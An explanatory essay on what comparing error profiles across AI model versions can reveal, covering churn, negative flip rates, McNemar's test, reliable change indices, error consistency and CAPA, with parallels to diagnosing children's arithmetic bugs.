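# What a comparison of errors across AI model versions can show about how the models work

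## What is an error profile, and what counts as a difference in kind?

To compare errors across versions of an AI model, a tester asks an old version and a new one the same questions and records which questions each gets wrong, how often, and what wrong answers it gives. Developers do this before a release, mainly to catch things that used to work and no longer do. Some researchers go further and conclude from the same kind of data that the new version works differently inside. They have a practical reason to try this. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that outsiders often have only behaviour to study, because the companies behind many leading models keep the training data and the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds) private.

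Suppose two versions add the same 1,000 pairs of numbers, and 100 of the pairs need a carry. The new version gets all 100 carry sums wrong and the other 900 right. The old version also makes 100 errors, but they fall at random, so about 10 are on carry sums and about 90 are on the rest. Both versions score 90%, but their errors show a clear difference between them. This difference matters in use. On another test where half the sums need a carry, the old version would still score about 90%, while the new one would drop to 50%.

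### The terms

Each of those sums is an item, meaning a single test question or input. A model version is one release or checkpoint (a saved state of the model) in a line of models. Its error profile consists of the items it gets wrong, how often it gets them wrong, and the wrong answers it gives. Frequency matters because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one. The sampling temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero the model always takes the most likely token. At higher settings less likely tokens come up more often, so the old version in the example might miss 21 + 34 in one run and get it right in the next.

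Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express the comparison of versions in symbols. Each checkpoint M<sub>t</sub> is produced from its predecessor M<sub>t−1</sub> by some intervention, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). If B measures some behaviour, a behavioural shift occurs when |B(M<sub>t</sub>) − B(M<sub>t−1</sub>)| > ε, where the tester picks the threshold ε to suit the measure. In their illustration, three successive checkpoints of a medical chatbot tell users in urgent cases to call for help 80%, 90% and 20% of the time, so with a threshold of 50 points only the last step counts as a shift. The result depends heavily on the choice of B. The two adding versions show no shift if B is overall accuracy, but a shift of about 90 points if B is accuracy on carry sums.

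Ciaperoni and colleagues count even a changed prompt as an intervention that yields a new checkpoint. When comparing model versions, it is safer to treat the prompt as a test condition and hold it fixed, because changing it can change the errors without changing the weights. The clearest example is prompting a model to write a chain of thought, the intermediate text before its final answer. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which language models chose between gambles almost perfectly rationally with a chain of thought, whereas without one their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. In psychologists' terms, an error is always a fact about performance (what a system does on a given occasion) rather than competence (what it is able to do).

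We also need to distinguish what a system does from how it does it. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) defines a decision rule as a function that maps inputs to outputs. A mechanism is the internal process that computes those outputs. The paper's example is two sorting algorithms, quicksort and mergesort. Quicksort picks one element of a list, puts the smaller elements on one side of it and the larger ones on the other, then does the same within each side. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both always return the same sorted list, so they are different mechanisms with the same decision rule. Without timing information, we couldn't tell which algorithm had produced the sorted lists, however many we examined.

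That is the basic difficulty with output-only evidence, which comes from a model's inputs and outputs without access to its weights or internal activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). A visible chain of thought is also output-only evidence, because the model wrote it, and it may or may not describe the computation behind the answer.

### Children's sums and single trials

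Researchers tried to infer a procedure from the mistakes it produces before language models existed. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, built a system to explain why a pupil makes a mistake in arithmetic, where earlier diagnosis had only identified the mistake. They treated a wrong answer as the correct output of a procedure with a fault, which they called a bug. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, recalls that they found a surprisingly large variety of bugs in ordinary subtraction. In one bug, which VanLehn analyses elsewhere, a pupil who has to borrow across a zero changes the zero to a nine but does not then borrow from the next column. For 305 − 127, this pupil writes 278 instead of 178.

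The year before, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) had described two pupils who had trouble with addition. One carried correctly but never cleared the carry, so it went into every later column as well. (A child who counts the carry on his fingers and forgets to bend them back would make this error.) The other, whenever a column needed a carry, wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units digit, so he added 27,493 and 1,509 and got 28,991. His teacher thought for much of the school year that he was answering at random, and the researchers at first thought so too.

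Applied to a single sum, these rules and the simpler fault of dropping the carry all fail, but with different answers:

| What the solver does with a carry | Answer to 328 + 917 |
|---|---|
| Carries correctly | 1,245 |
| Drops the carry | 1,235 |
| Never clears the carry | 1,345 |
| Writes the carry digit and forgets the units digit | 131 |

The diagnoses of Brown and colleagues are persuasive for two reasons. A proposed bug predicts the pupil's exact answers to sums he has not yet done, which a vague description such as "weak at carrying" cannot do. The second pupil's fault also appeared in his multiplication, where for 8 × 6 inside a longer problem he wrote the 4 of 48 and ignored the 8. A fault that reappears in another task suggests a shared component, which is some evidence about how he worked. But he got 17 + 8 right, although it needs a carry, and the researchers guessed that he did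 easy sums by another method, perhaps counting on his fingers. So one solver may have several procedures, and its errors can change because it switches between them.

His case is also relevant to the old version in the opening example. Calling its errors random means that they are unrelated to carrying, but they may still follow a pattern that nobody has looked for.

Brown and VanLehn report that their group's programs analysed the work of thousands of students and produced an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. But Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, say that such programs fail to diagnose the errors of about half of the children analysed.

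A recent revival of the method, applied to both people and AI models, has a similar limit. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the puzzle correctly. The researchers kept an edited program only if it reproduced the wrong grid exactly. They matched 49.1% of the human errors and roughly half of the machine errors. For the human errors they matched, a median of two distinct programs produced each wrong grid, so we often cannot tell from a single wrong answer even which faulty rule the solver applied. The researchers add that their programs do not describe how a person or model arrived at the rule.

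Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, supplied the other half of the idea. In 1964, David Green argued for what he called molecular psychophysics, which would predict a person's response to each individual stimulus, not just average responses. According to Geirhos and colleagues, he also expected accuracy to become a poor measure once models of perception improved. Berg (1992), in *A profile analysis model*, applied Green's approach to people listening to complex sounds. Berg separately estimated how much weight a listener gave to each component of the sound and how much internal noise the listener added, using the trial-by-trial relation between sound and response. A comparison of model versions also needs to separate the pattern from the noise, because an average mixes the two.

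### Three claims in one phrase

When someone calls the errors of two versions "qualitatively different", the phrase may carry any of three claims:

- The versions fail on different items.
- They give different types of wrong answer.
- They compute their answers differently.

A tester can check the claims about items and answers by looking at outputs, given an agreed way to sort wrong answers into types, but can only infer whether the claim about computation is true.

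In practice, too, one of these claims can be true when another is false. Brown and colleagues describe two pupils who both get 328 + 917 wrong, but one answers 1,345 and the other's rule gives 131, so they make different types of error on the same item. Two versions could both drop carries, one only in the tens column and the other only in the hundreds, and would then make the same type of error on different items. Two solvers could also agree on every item and every wrong answer while working differently. If one computes 7 + 8 = 15 and drops the 1, and the other has memorised a table in which the entry for 7 and 8 is 5, both will answer 75 for 47 + 38.

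Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are a necessary but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies, by which they mean algorithms. They conclude that if two systems' errors overlap no more than chance predicts, the systems are using different strategies. This holds only when errors are systematic. If the old adding version is run twice at a temperature above zero, its two sets of errors may overlap no more than chance predicts, even though the model and its weights are the same.

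### Marr's levels

"Computes differently" is ambiguous, and a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) helps to clarify it. Marr explained a cash register at three levels. The top level is what the register computes and why. It does addition, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. The middle level is the algorithm and the way it represents numbers, such as Arabic numerals added from the right with carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child and a cash register may follow the same algorithm in very different hardware. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on consciousness in AI, uses sorting algorithms to illustrate the middle level.

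For a language model, Ku and colleagues place the weights at the bottom level. Any retraining changes the weights, so no one needs a study of errors to show that a retrained version differs at that level. But whether the algorithm also changed is worth arguing about.

Marr thought that errors could help identify which algorithm a system uses, because different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. Ku and colleagues apply this idea to models that take both images and text. When asked to describe several objects at once, these models attach the colour of one object to the shape of another, as people do under some conditions, and they make this error more often when the objects share more features. Ku and colleagues infer that the models process the objects in parallel.

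Some systematic errors can be explained without appealing to an algorithm. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29. One explanation is that training rewards a model for predicting text, and 30 presumably appears in text more often than 29. If a later version counted 29 letters correctly, that alone would not show whether it had learned a new way to count or had only become less biased toward common numbers.

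### The inference

People who compare two versions and conclude that the new one reasons differently rely on an argument of this form:

1. Between the old version and the new one, the errors changed in a systematic way.
2. The best explanation of that change is that the new version computes its answers by a different mechanism.
3. So the mechanism changed.

Enough repeated testing can establish that the errors changed systematically. The second premise is harder to establish because it ranks one explanation above its rivals, and the answers alone don't show which explanation is best. Marr made an inference of this kind with some success. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two algorithms for stereo vision, which matches the left eye's image to the right eye's. Evidence from human perception persuaded them that the brain used something roughly like their 1979 algorithm and not their 1976 one.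 But they had written out both algorithms and could work out what each would do with a given pair of images. Someone comparing two releases of a language model seldom has even one candidate algorithm written out, and usually has to come up with an explanation after seeing the errors.

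## Which answers changed between two versions, and how much of the change is noise?

Anyone who argues that a model's mechanism changed because its errors changed must first show that the errors did change, and overall scores can't show this. Suppose a new version scores two percentage points higher than the old one on 1,000 items. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) describes three patterns that fit such a gain. The new version's chance of answering correctly may have risen by 0.02 on every item. It may have learned 20 items that the old version always got wrong and be unchanged on the other 980. Or it may have gained 150 items and lost 130, so that 280 results changed but the total rose by only 20.

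### Negative flips and churn

Churn is the share of items whose result changed in either direction, so in the last case it is 28%. A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give an example from Qwen, a family of open-weight models. When they asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale and Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

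The negative flip rate comes from image classification, where *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined it as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test images. The paper compared two networks with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. Both labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one network with the other would cause 5.2% negative flips with no gain in accuracy. A new random start is therefore enough to change many of the errors, which is a reason to be cautious about treating changed errors as evidence that a model works in a new way.

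Yan and colleagues also showed that negative flips can fall while the number of errors stays the same. They trained a new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one had labelled correctly. This cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed at about 30%.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied the measure to language model updates, such as the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2 (Meta's open-weight models). The paper pointed out that the measure misses items that both versions get wrong with different answers. It proposed a second measure that includes these items, because a user who has learned to work around an old mistake will notice a new one.

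Negative flip rates from different papers are often not comparable. Yan and colleagues divide by all items, while Sheng and Lu divide only by the items that the old version got right. If the old version got 600 of 1,000 items right and the new one gets 60 of those wrong, the rate is 6% by Yan and colleagues' definition and 10% by Sheng and Lu's.

Churn is usually much larger than the change in the score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy, which takes less memory or computation to run because, for example, it stores the weights less precisely. The median churn was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

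### How often a version disagrees with itself

Some answers change even when the model hasn't been updated. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran a small version of Llama 3.1 twice on the same 25,282 questions, with the same command and at temperature zero, and 1.3% of the results flipped between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Storing the model at 8-bit precision flipped 8.7% of the results but left its accuracy unchanged.

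Sampling adds far more noise. Kübler and colleagues also ran the model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They chose a temperature of 0.3 because it flipped about 20% of the results in each run. If 20% of results differ between single runs of two versions, sampling alone could therefore explain the difference.

The natural baseline is how often the old version disagrees with itself when run twice. Suppose the old version gets an item right with probability p and the new one with probability q. Two independent runs of the old version then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the new version with probability 2q(1 − q). A run of the old version and a run of the new one disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which equals the average of the two self-disagreements plus (p − q)². Subtracting the average self-disagreement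 from the disagreement between versions therefore leaves the squared change in the probability of a correct answer, averaged across items.

The remainder can be small even when the change is real. For an item that goes from p = 0.3 to q = 0.5, single runs of the two versions disagree 50% of the time, and noise accounts for 46 of those 50 percentage points. The tester should rerun the new version too, because an update can make a model more or less variable.

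How many runs are worthwhile depends on where the noise comes from. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, prediction noise was typically larger than data noise when the models answered the same questions, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores typically need to differ by 11 points to be significantly different if the tester ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Data noise matters when someone uses results on 500 physics questions to draw conclusions about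 physics questions in general, but not when the claim is only that the answers to those 500 changed.

Kübler and colleagues base their own method on a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the items on which the two versions agree and uses only the b items that the new version lost and the c items that it gained:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the versions are equally accurate, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It is 20 for a version that gained 20 correct answers and lost none, which is strong evidence of improvement. It is only 1.4 for a version that gained 150 and lost 130, although the score rose by the same two points. With a refined form of the test and about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues could detect a loss of 0.3 points in a larger Llama model.

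But McNemar's test only compares gains with losses. If a new version gains 200 items and loses 200, the difference is zero even though 400 results changed, so the test can show that one version is better but not that both make errors on the same items. A non-significant result doesn't establish that the accuracies are close either. Singh calculates how many items a tester needs to show that the accuracies are within a chosen margin, and the number grows in proportion to the churn. For two compressed copies of one Qwen model with 17.7% churn between them, a tester needs 2,730 items to show that the accuracies are within two points.

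### Ten answers to every question

Cacioli used repeated sampling to look for changes question by question. He took 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics, and asked each model every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. He compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with 7 or 8 billion weights, and switched off Qwen 3's thinking mode.

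To decide which items had changed, he adapted the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error. For each item,

RCI = (p<sub>new</sub> − p<sub>old</sub>) / S<sub>diff</sub>

where p is the share of the ten answers that were right. S<sub>diff</sub> is the standard error of the difference, √(SEM<sub>old</sub>² + SEM<sub>new</sub>²). Each version's SEM (standard error of measurement) is SD(p) × √(1 − r), where SD(p) is the spread of p across the items and r is a reliability score. Cacioli estimated r by repeatedly splitting the ten answers into two halves and checking how well the halves agreed. He counted an item as reliably changed if its RCI was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

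In both pairs, both versions always got more than half of the items right or always got them wrong. He called the rest analysable.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Reliably changed, of all 2,000 items | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Analysable items | 952 | 652 |
| Improved, of analysable items | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Deteriorated, of analysable items | 28.4% | 39.0% |
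| Median size of a reliable change in p | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Subject with more losses than gains | Physics | Law |

The items that changed for Llama were mostly different from those that changed for Qwen. Among the items analysable in both pairs, the two sets of RCI values had a correlation of only 0.11. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) also found more change in Qwen than in Llama, with 22.6% of instances regressing from Qwen 2.5 to 3 and 6.7% from Llama 3 to 3.1.

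Cacioli also compared these results with the usual method, in which each version answers once at temperature zero. Of the 425 Llama items in this comparison that had reliably changed, 179 (42%) showed no change under the usual method. This can happen when the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.6 to 0.9 between versions, because the correct answer was already the most likely one. Of the 329 items that flipped under the usual method, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed.

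The Llama counts are inconsistent, however. A change in 21.3% of 2,000 items is 426 items, but 33.7% and 28.4% of the 952 analysable items add up to 591. For Qwen, both calculations give 560.

A bigger problem is that the threshold is too low for many items. For the Llama pair, S<sub>diff</sub> is 0.085, so an item that goes from three correct answers in ten to five has an RCI of 0.2 / 0.085 = 2.35 and counts as reliably changed. But a binomial calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a standard error of about 0.21 for that difference (√(0.3 × 0.7/10 + 0.5 × 0.5/10)), so the change is slightly smaller than one standard error. By the same calculation, if both versions had a 40% chance of getting an item right, their scores out of ten would differ by two or more about half the time, and each such difference would count as a reliable change.

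S<sub>diff</sub> is so small because it averages the noise over all the items, including the many that a version always gets right or always gets wrong. Those items add almost no noise, while items in the middle of the range have much more than the average. Cacioli lists the single S<sub>diff</sub> as a limitation but suggests that it makes his analysis conservative, because he found even more reliable change when he calculated S<sub>diff</sub> separately for items of different difficulty. The binomial calculation suggests the opposite for items in the middle, where the single S<sub>diff</sub> understates the noise and so makes too many changes look reliable.

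Many of the changes are too large to be explained by sampling noise. Half of the 426 Llama items, or about 213, changed by at least five answers in ten. Sampling noise alone would produce a change that large on at most about 4% of items, or roughly 40 of the 952. The Qwen changes were even larger. Both updates therefore changed which questions the models could answer, but the 21% figure for Llama probably includes a good deal of noise. Some of the 179 changes that did not show up when comparing single answers may also be noise.

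Cacioli checked the results against chance by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times and counting the reliable gains and losses each time. Qwen's 254 losses did not exceed 299, the cut-off for the top 5% of shuffles. This doesn't show that the losses were noise, because the check, like McNemar's test, could probably only show whether gains outnumber losses or the reverse. The cut-offs of 229 for Llama and 299 for Qwen are almost exactly those for the number of heads in 426 and 560 tosses of a fair coin. We'd expect this if each shuffle swapped an item's two sets of ten answers as whole blocks, which reverses the direction of a change but leaves its size the same.

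For Llama, Cacioli reports that the 321 gains and the 270 losses both exceeded the cut-off of 229. But those figures come from the larger count of 591 items, while the cut-off seems to come from the smaller count. The percentages for the full benchmark imply 220 gains and 206 losses, both below 229. A better check would be to draw ten more answers per item from the old version, compare them with its first ten, and count how many items the index flags when the model hasn't changed.

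### Regression to the mean

Luck also affects the direction of the changes. If a version gets an item wrong ten times out of ten, this may be partly bad luck, and its score will tend to rise when it is tested again, even without an update. Perfect scores that were partly good luck will tend to fall. This is regression to the mean, and Cacioli's results match this pattern. Among the analysable items that Llama 3 got right at most two times out of ten, 163 reliably improved and none deteriorated. Among those it got right at least eight times, 105 deteriorated and none improved.

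Part of this is arithmetic, since a score of zero can't fall. The rule for excluding items strengthens the effect, because an item that Llama 3 always got wrong stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 got it right at least once. This guaranteed that every such item improved. The paper's counts imply that 382 of the 952 analysable Llama items started at zero or ten out of ten.

Cacioli accepts that regression explains much of this pattern but argues that it can't be the whole cause, because its effect wouldn't depend on subject. Llama 3.1 had only 0.66 gains for every loss in physics, although it gained in the other three subjects. Qwen 3 gained in physics but had 0.80 gains for every loss in law. This is a good argument against luck, which would be unlikely to lower a model's average over 500 questions with ten answers each. It is a weaker argument against the possibility that an update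 reshuffles which questions a model can answer. Reshuffling would cause the most losses in the subjects where the old version was strongest, and these may differ between Llama and Qwen. Ruling it out would require comparing subjects at the same starting accuracy. The link between subject and type of change was also weak in both pairs (0.12 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1).

### Frontier models in 2026

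Cacioli leaves open whether his findings extend to the largest models. Comparisons of frontier versions from 2026 tend to use far fewer items, and noise has already made some of them misleading. An earlier draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on four shared scenarios, and Opus 4.7 appeared clearly worse at holding back advice in conversations about emotional support. When the researchers ran both models on the same 30 scenarios, Opus 4.7 was better.

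In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) made 30 mechanics problems impossible by changing one value or assumption in each, then gave them to models. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 of them and Opus 4.8 rejected 7. In two comparisons, a newer version of a model rejected more problems than an older one, but only one of those gaps appeared again on retesting.

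Answers to hard questions are especially likely to change between attempts by the same model. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, gave each model 20 attempts at each question. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 of 100 questions at least once, but for 19 of those, no more than three of its attempts were correct. If a model solves a question 15% of the time, two attempts at it will give one right and one wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

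*ContractBench* (2026) has better evidence of a real fall. It tests whether AI agents keep details such as a long web address exactly intact while they work. On one group of exact-copying tasks, the average score fell from 0.80 for GPT-5 to 0.47 for GPT-5.1. There were only three runs per task, so the fall across the group is more convincing than a fall on any single task. If the same model has an even chance of completing a task and is given two sets of three runs, its number of successes will differ by at least two about 22% of the time.

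When answers change between versions clearly more than they vary between repeated runs of the same version, the decision rule has changed. For a model that samples its answers, the rule gives a probability for each possible answer to a question, so a rise from one correct answer in ten to nine in ten means that those probabilities shifted. The items also show where the change happened, such as in physics for Llama 3.1, but not why. Llama 3.1 may have got more physics questions wrong because it was trained on less physics, became worse at matching its answer to one of ten options, or started to work out physics problems differently.

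Sheng and Lu found no measure that reliably predicted negative flips across six updates, even with access to the models' probabilities and internal states. The old version's low confidence only partly explained the flips, and it explained less on harder tasks. The measures that helped most on multiple-choice questions differed from those that helped on harder mathematics and code, which suggests that negative flips have more than one cause.

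## Do two versions fail on the same questions more often than chance predicts?

Churn is hard to interpret on its own, because versions that make many errors can disagree on more questions than versions that make few. Two unrelated systems will also get some of the same questions wrong by chance. Error consistency compares the overlap between two systems' errors with the overlap expected from their accuracies alone. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020 by adapting Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic that social scientists use to measure how much two people agree when sorting the same cases into categories.

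### Calculating error consistency

Suppose an old version gets 90% of 1,000 items right and a new version gets 95% right, so they make 100 and 50 errors. The observed agreement, c<sub>obs</sub>, is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement, c<sub>exp</sub>, is what two independent systems with accuracies p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> would reach:

c<sub>exp</sub> = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)

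The first term is the chance that both are right and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Here they are 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which add up to 0.86. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>)

Since the number of errors is fixed, kappa depends only on how many of them the versions share:

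| Errors in common | Items both get right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 855 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 30 | 880 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 900 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

Kappa also equals one minus the observed churn divided by the churn expected by chance. If their errors were independent, two versions with these accuracies would differ on 14% of items. When they share 50 errors, they differ on 5%, so kappa is 1 − 5/14 = 0.64.

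In that last case, the new version repaired 50 old errors and introduced none. Kappa was still only 0.64, the highest value these accuracies allow, because each repaired item counts as a disagreement. If the new version had repaired 90 of the 100 errors, kappa would be only 0.17, and if it had repaired all of them, kappa would be 0. A low kappa between an old version and a much better one may therefore result entirely from repaired errors. A tester can check for this by reporting the highest possible kappa next to the actual one and by counting negative flips, which are zero when the new version only repairs errors.

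Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa in terms of copying. In their model, one system sometimes copies the other's result on an item, right or wrong, and otherwise produces its own independently. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the probability of copying. If their accuracies differ, the copying probability that corresponds to a given kappa depends on which system copies. By their formula, the kappa of 0.36 in the example would fit either a new version that copies 28% of the old one's results or an old version that copies 53% of the new one's.

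Estimates of kappa are also noisy. Klein and colleagues measure the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw many new samples from the original items, allowing repeats, and see how much kappa varies across them. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%, because a system that makes few errors gives little to compare. The example has enough items, but the new version is more accurate than they recommend. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the example's kappa of 0.36 at about 0.26 to 0.46.

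### Networks and people

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether neural networks that classify images work the way human vision does. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some images were line drawings or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ten people took part in each of these experiments. The researchers gave the same images to sixteen standard convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. All sixteen had learned from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

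On the images with conflicting shape and texture, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a kappa of only 0.068 with people. CORnet-S did no better, at 0.066, although its designers modelled it on the primate visual system and gave it feedback connections that ResNet-50 lacks. But the two networks had a kappa of 0.711 with each other. The highest kappa for any pair of networks was 0.793, between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network on line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks used fairly similar strategies, and that people very likely used a different one.

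When Klein and colleagues added uncertainty intervals to a later comparison of 52 image models with people, the gap between people and models remained, but each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Testers who track kappa across versions should expect the same problem, because a small change from one release to the next may be noise.

Some newer models share human errors. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that people had classified in an earlier experiment. In the 2020 comparison, people had averaged 75% on silhouettes and the networks 54%. In the new test, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people. Four of those 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with people as people were with each other, while the median for the other 30 was 78% of that level. With only 80 images the exact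 ranking is uncertain, but higher accuracy did not guarantee more humanlike errors. Athreya and Malladi caution that matching human responses doesn't imply humanlike internal mechanisms.

### Adding the answer probabilities

Error consistency is calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong. If two versions both miss an item but choose different wrong answers, they count as agreeing. The measure also leaves out the probabilities the versions assign to their answers. If one version gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and the next gives them 51% and 49%, the top answer changes although each probability has changed by only two percentage points.

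Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address both problems with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). For each multiple-choice question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and add up the products. The total is the chance that an answer drawn from one model would match an answer drawn from the other. Its average over all questions is the observed agreement. If every question has m options, the expected agreement is

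c<sub>exp</sub> = p̄<sub>1</sub>p̄<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p̄<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p̄<sub>2</sub>) / (m − 1)

where p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the right option. The division by m − 1 comes from assuming that independent models spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then puts these two quantities into the same formula as kappa.

A model can have a low CAPA even when it is compared with itself. Suppose that on every ten-option question, a model gives 60% probability to the right option and 40% to one wrong option. Its observed agreement with itself is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and the expected agreement is about 0.38, so its CAPA is only about 0.23. A model gets a CAPA of 1 with itself only if it puts all its probability on one option every time. CAPA between two versions can also change when the new version becomes more or less sure of the same answers.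 A tester should therefore calculate the old version's CAPA with itself before deciding that its CAPA with the new version is low.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether better models make more similar mistakes. They collected the results of 130 language models on 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro and 23 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA with the models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both sets, a correlation the researchers describe as strong. The trend also appeared when they used only each model's top answer and when they used ordinary error consistency, so it wasn't just an effect of confidence.

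The trend was steeper for models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests. For one pair of similar size, Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, CAPA rose from 0.04 to 0.17 after instruction tuning. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar data for this stage. A change in confidence could also explain part of the rise.

If strong models from rival developers already share many errors, a high kappa between two releases from one developer is weaker evidence about what those releases have in common. One way to check is to compare the new version with a rival that is as accurate as the old version. If their kappa is about the same as the kappa between the old and new versions, the shared errors are not evidence that the new version inherited its way of working from the old one.

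### Counting identical wrong answers

On many multiple-choice questions, one wrong option is much more tempting than the others. CAPA's expected agreement doesn't account for this, so two models that choose the same tempting option get a higher similarity score than they should. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for this by checking how often other models choose the same wrong answer.

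Each model answers every question five times. Pairing each of one model's answers with each of the other's gives 25 pairings per question. After excluding the pairings in which both answers are right, the score is the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose that on one question the first model gives the wrong answer C three times and is right twice, while the second answers C twice, gives the wrong answer D once, and is right twice. Both are right in 2 × 2 = 4 pairings, which leaves 21. Both answer C in 3 × 2 = 6 of those, so the score is 6/21, or about 0.29.

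The score expected by chance is

e<sub>1</sub>e<sub>2</sub> / (e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub> − e<sub>1</sub>e<sub>2</sub>) × h

where e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is. The last term, h, is the chance that two wrong answers match, which Tieman and Markou estimate from all the models except the two they are comparing.

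In the example, both error rates are 0.6. If the other models spread their wrong answers evenly over three options, h is 1/3 and the expected score is 0.14, so 0.29 is well above chance. But if 90% of the other models' wrong answers are C and the rest are D, h is 0.82 and the expected score is 0.35, so 0.29 is below chance.

In the full analysis, Tieman and Markou average h over the questions and pool the error rates. This removes much of the agreement caused by tempting options, but not the agreement caused by some questions being harder than others, because the fraction is calculated as if the two models' errors were independent. Because h is estimated from other models, the correction also treats a false claim that most models have learned as a tempting option and discounts it.

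Tieman and Markou then tested whether ordinary writing could predict which models would fail together. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses to each. They measured how different two models' writing was by compressing pairs of responses. Compression saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts take up less space together when they have many patterns in common. They repeated this with scrambled copies, which contained the same bytes in random order, to remove the part of the difference that came only from which characters the models used.

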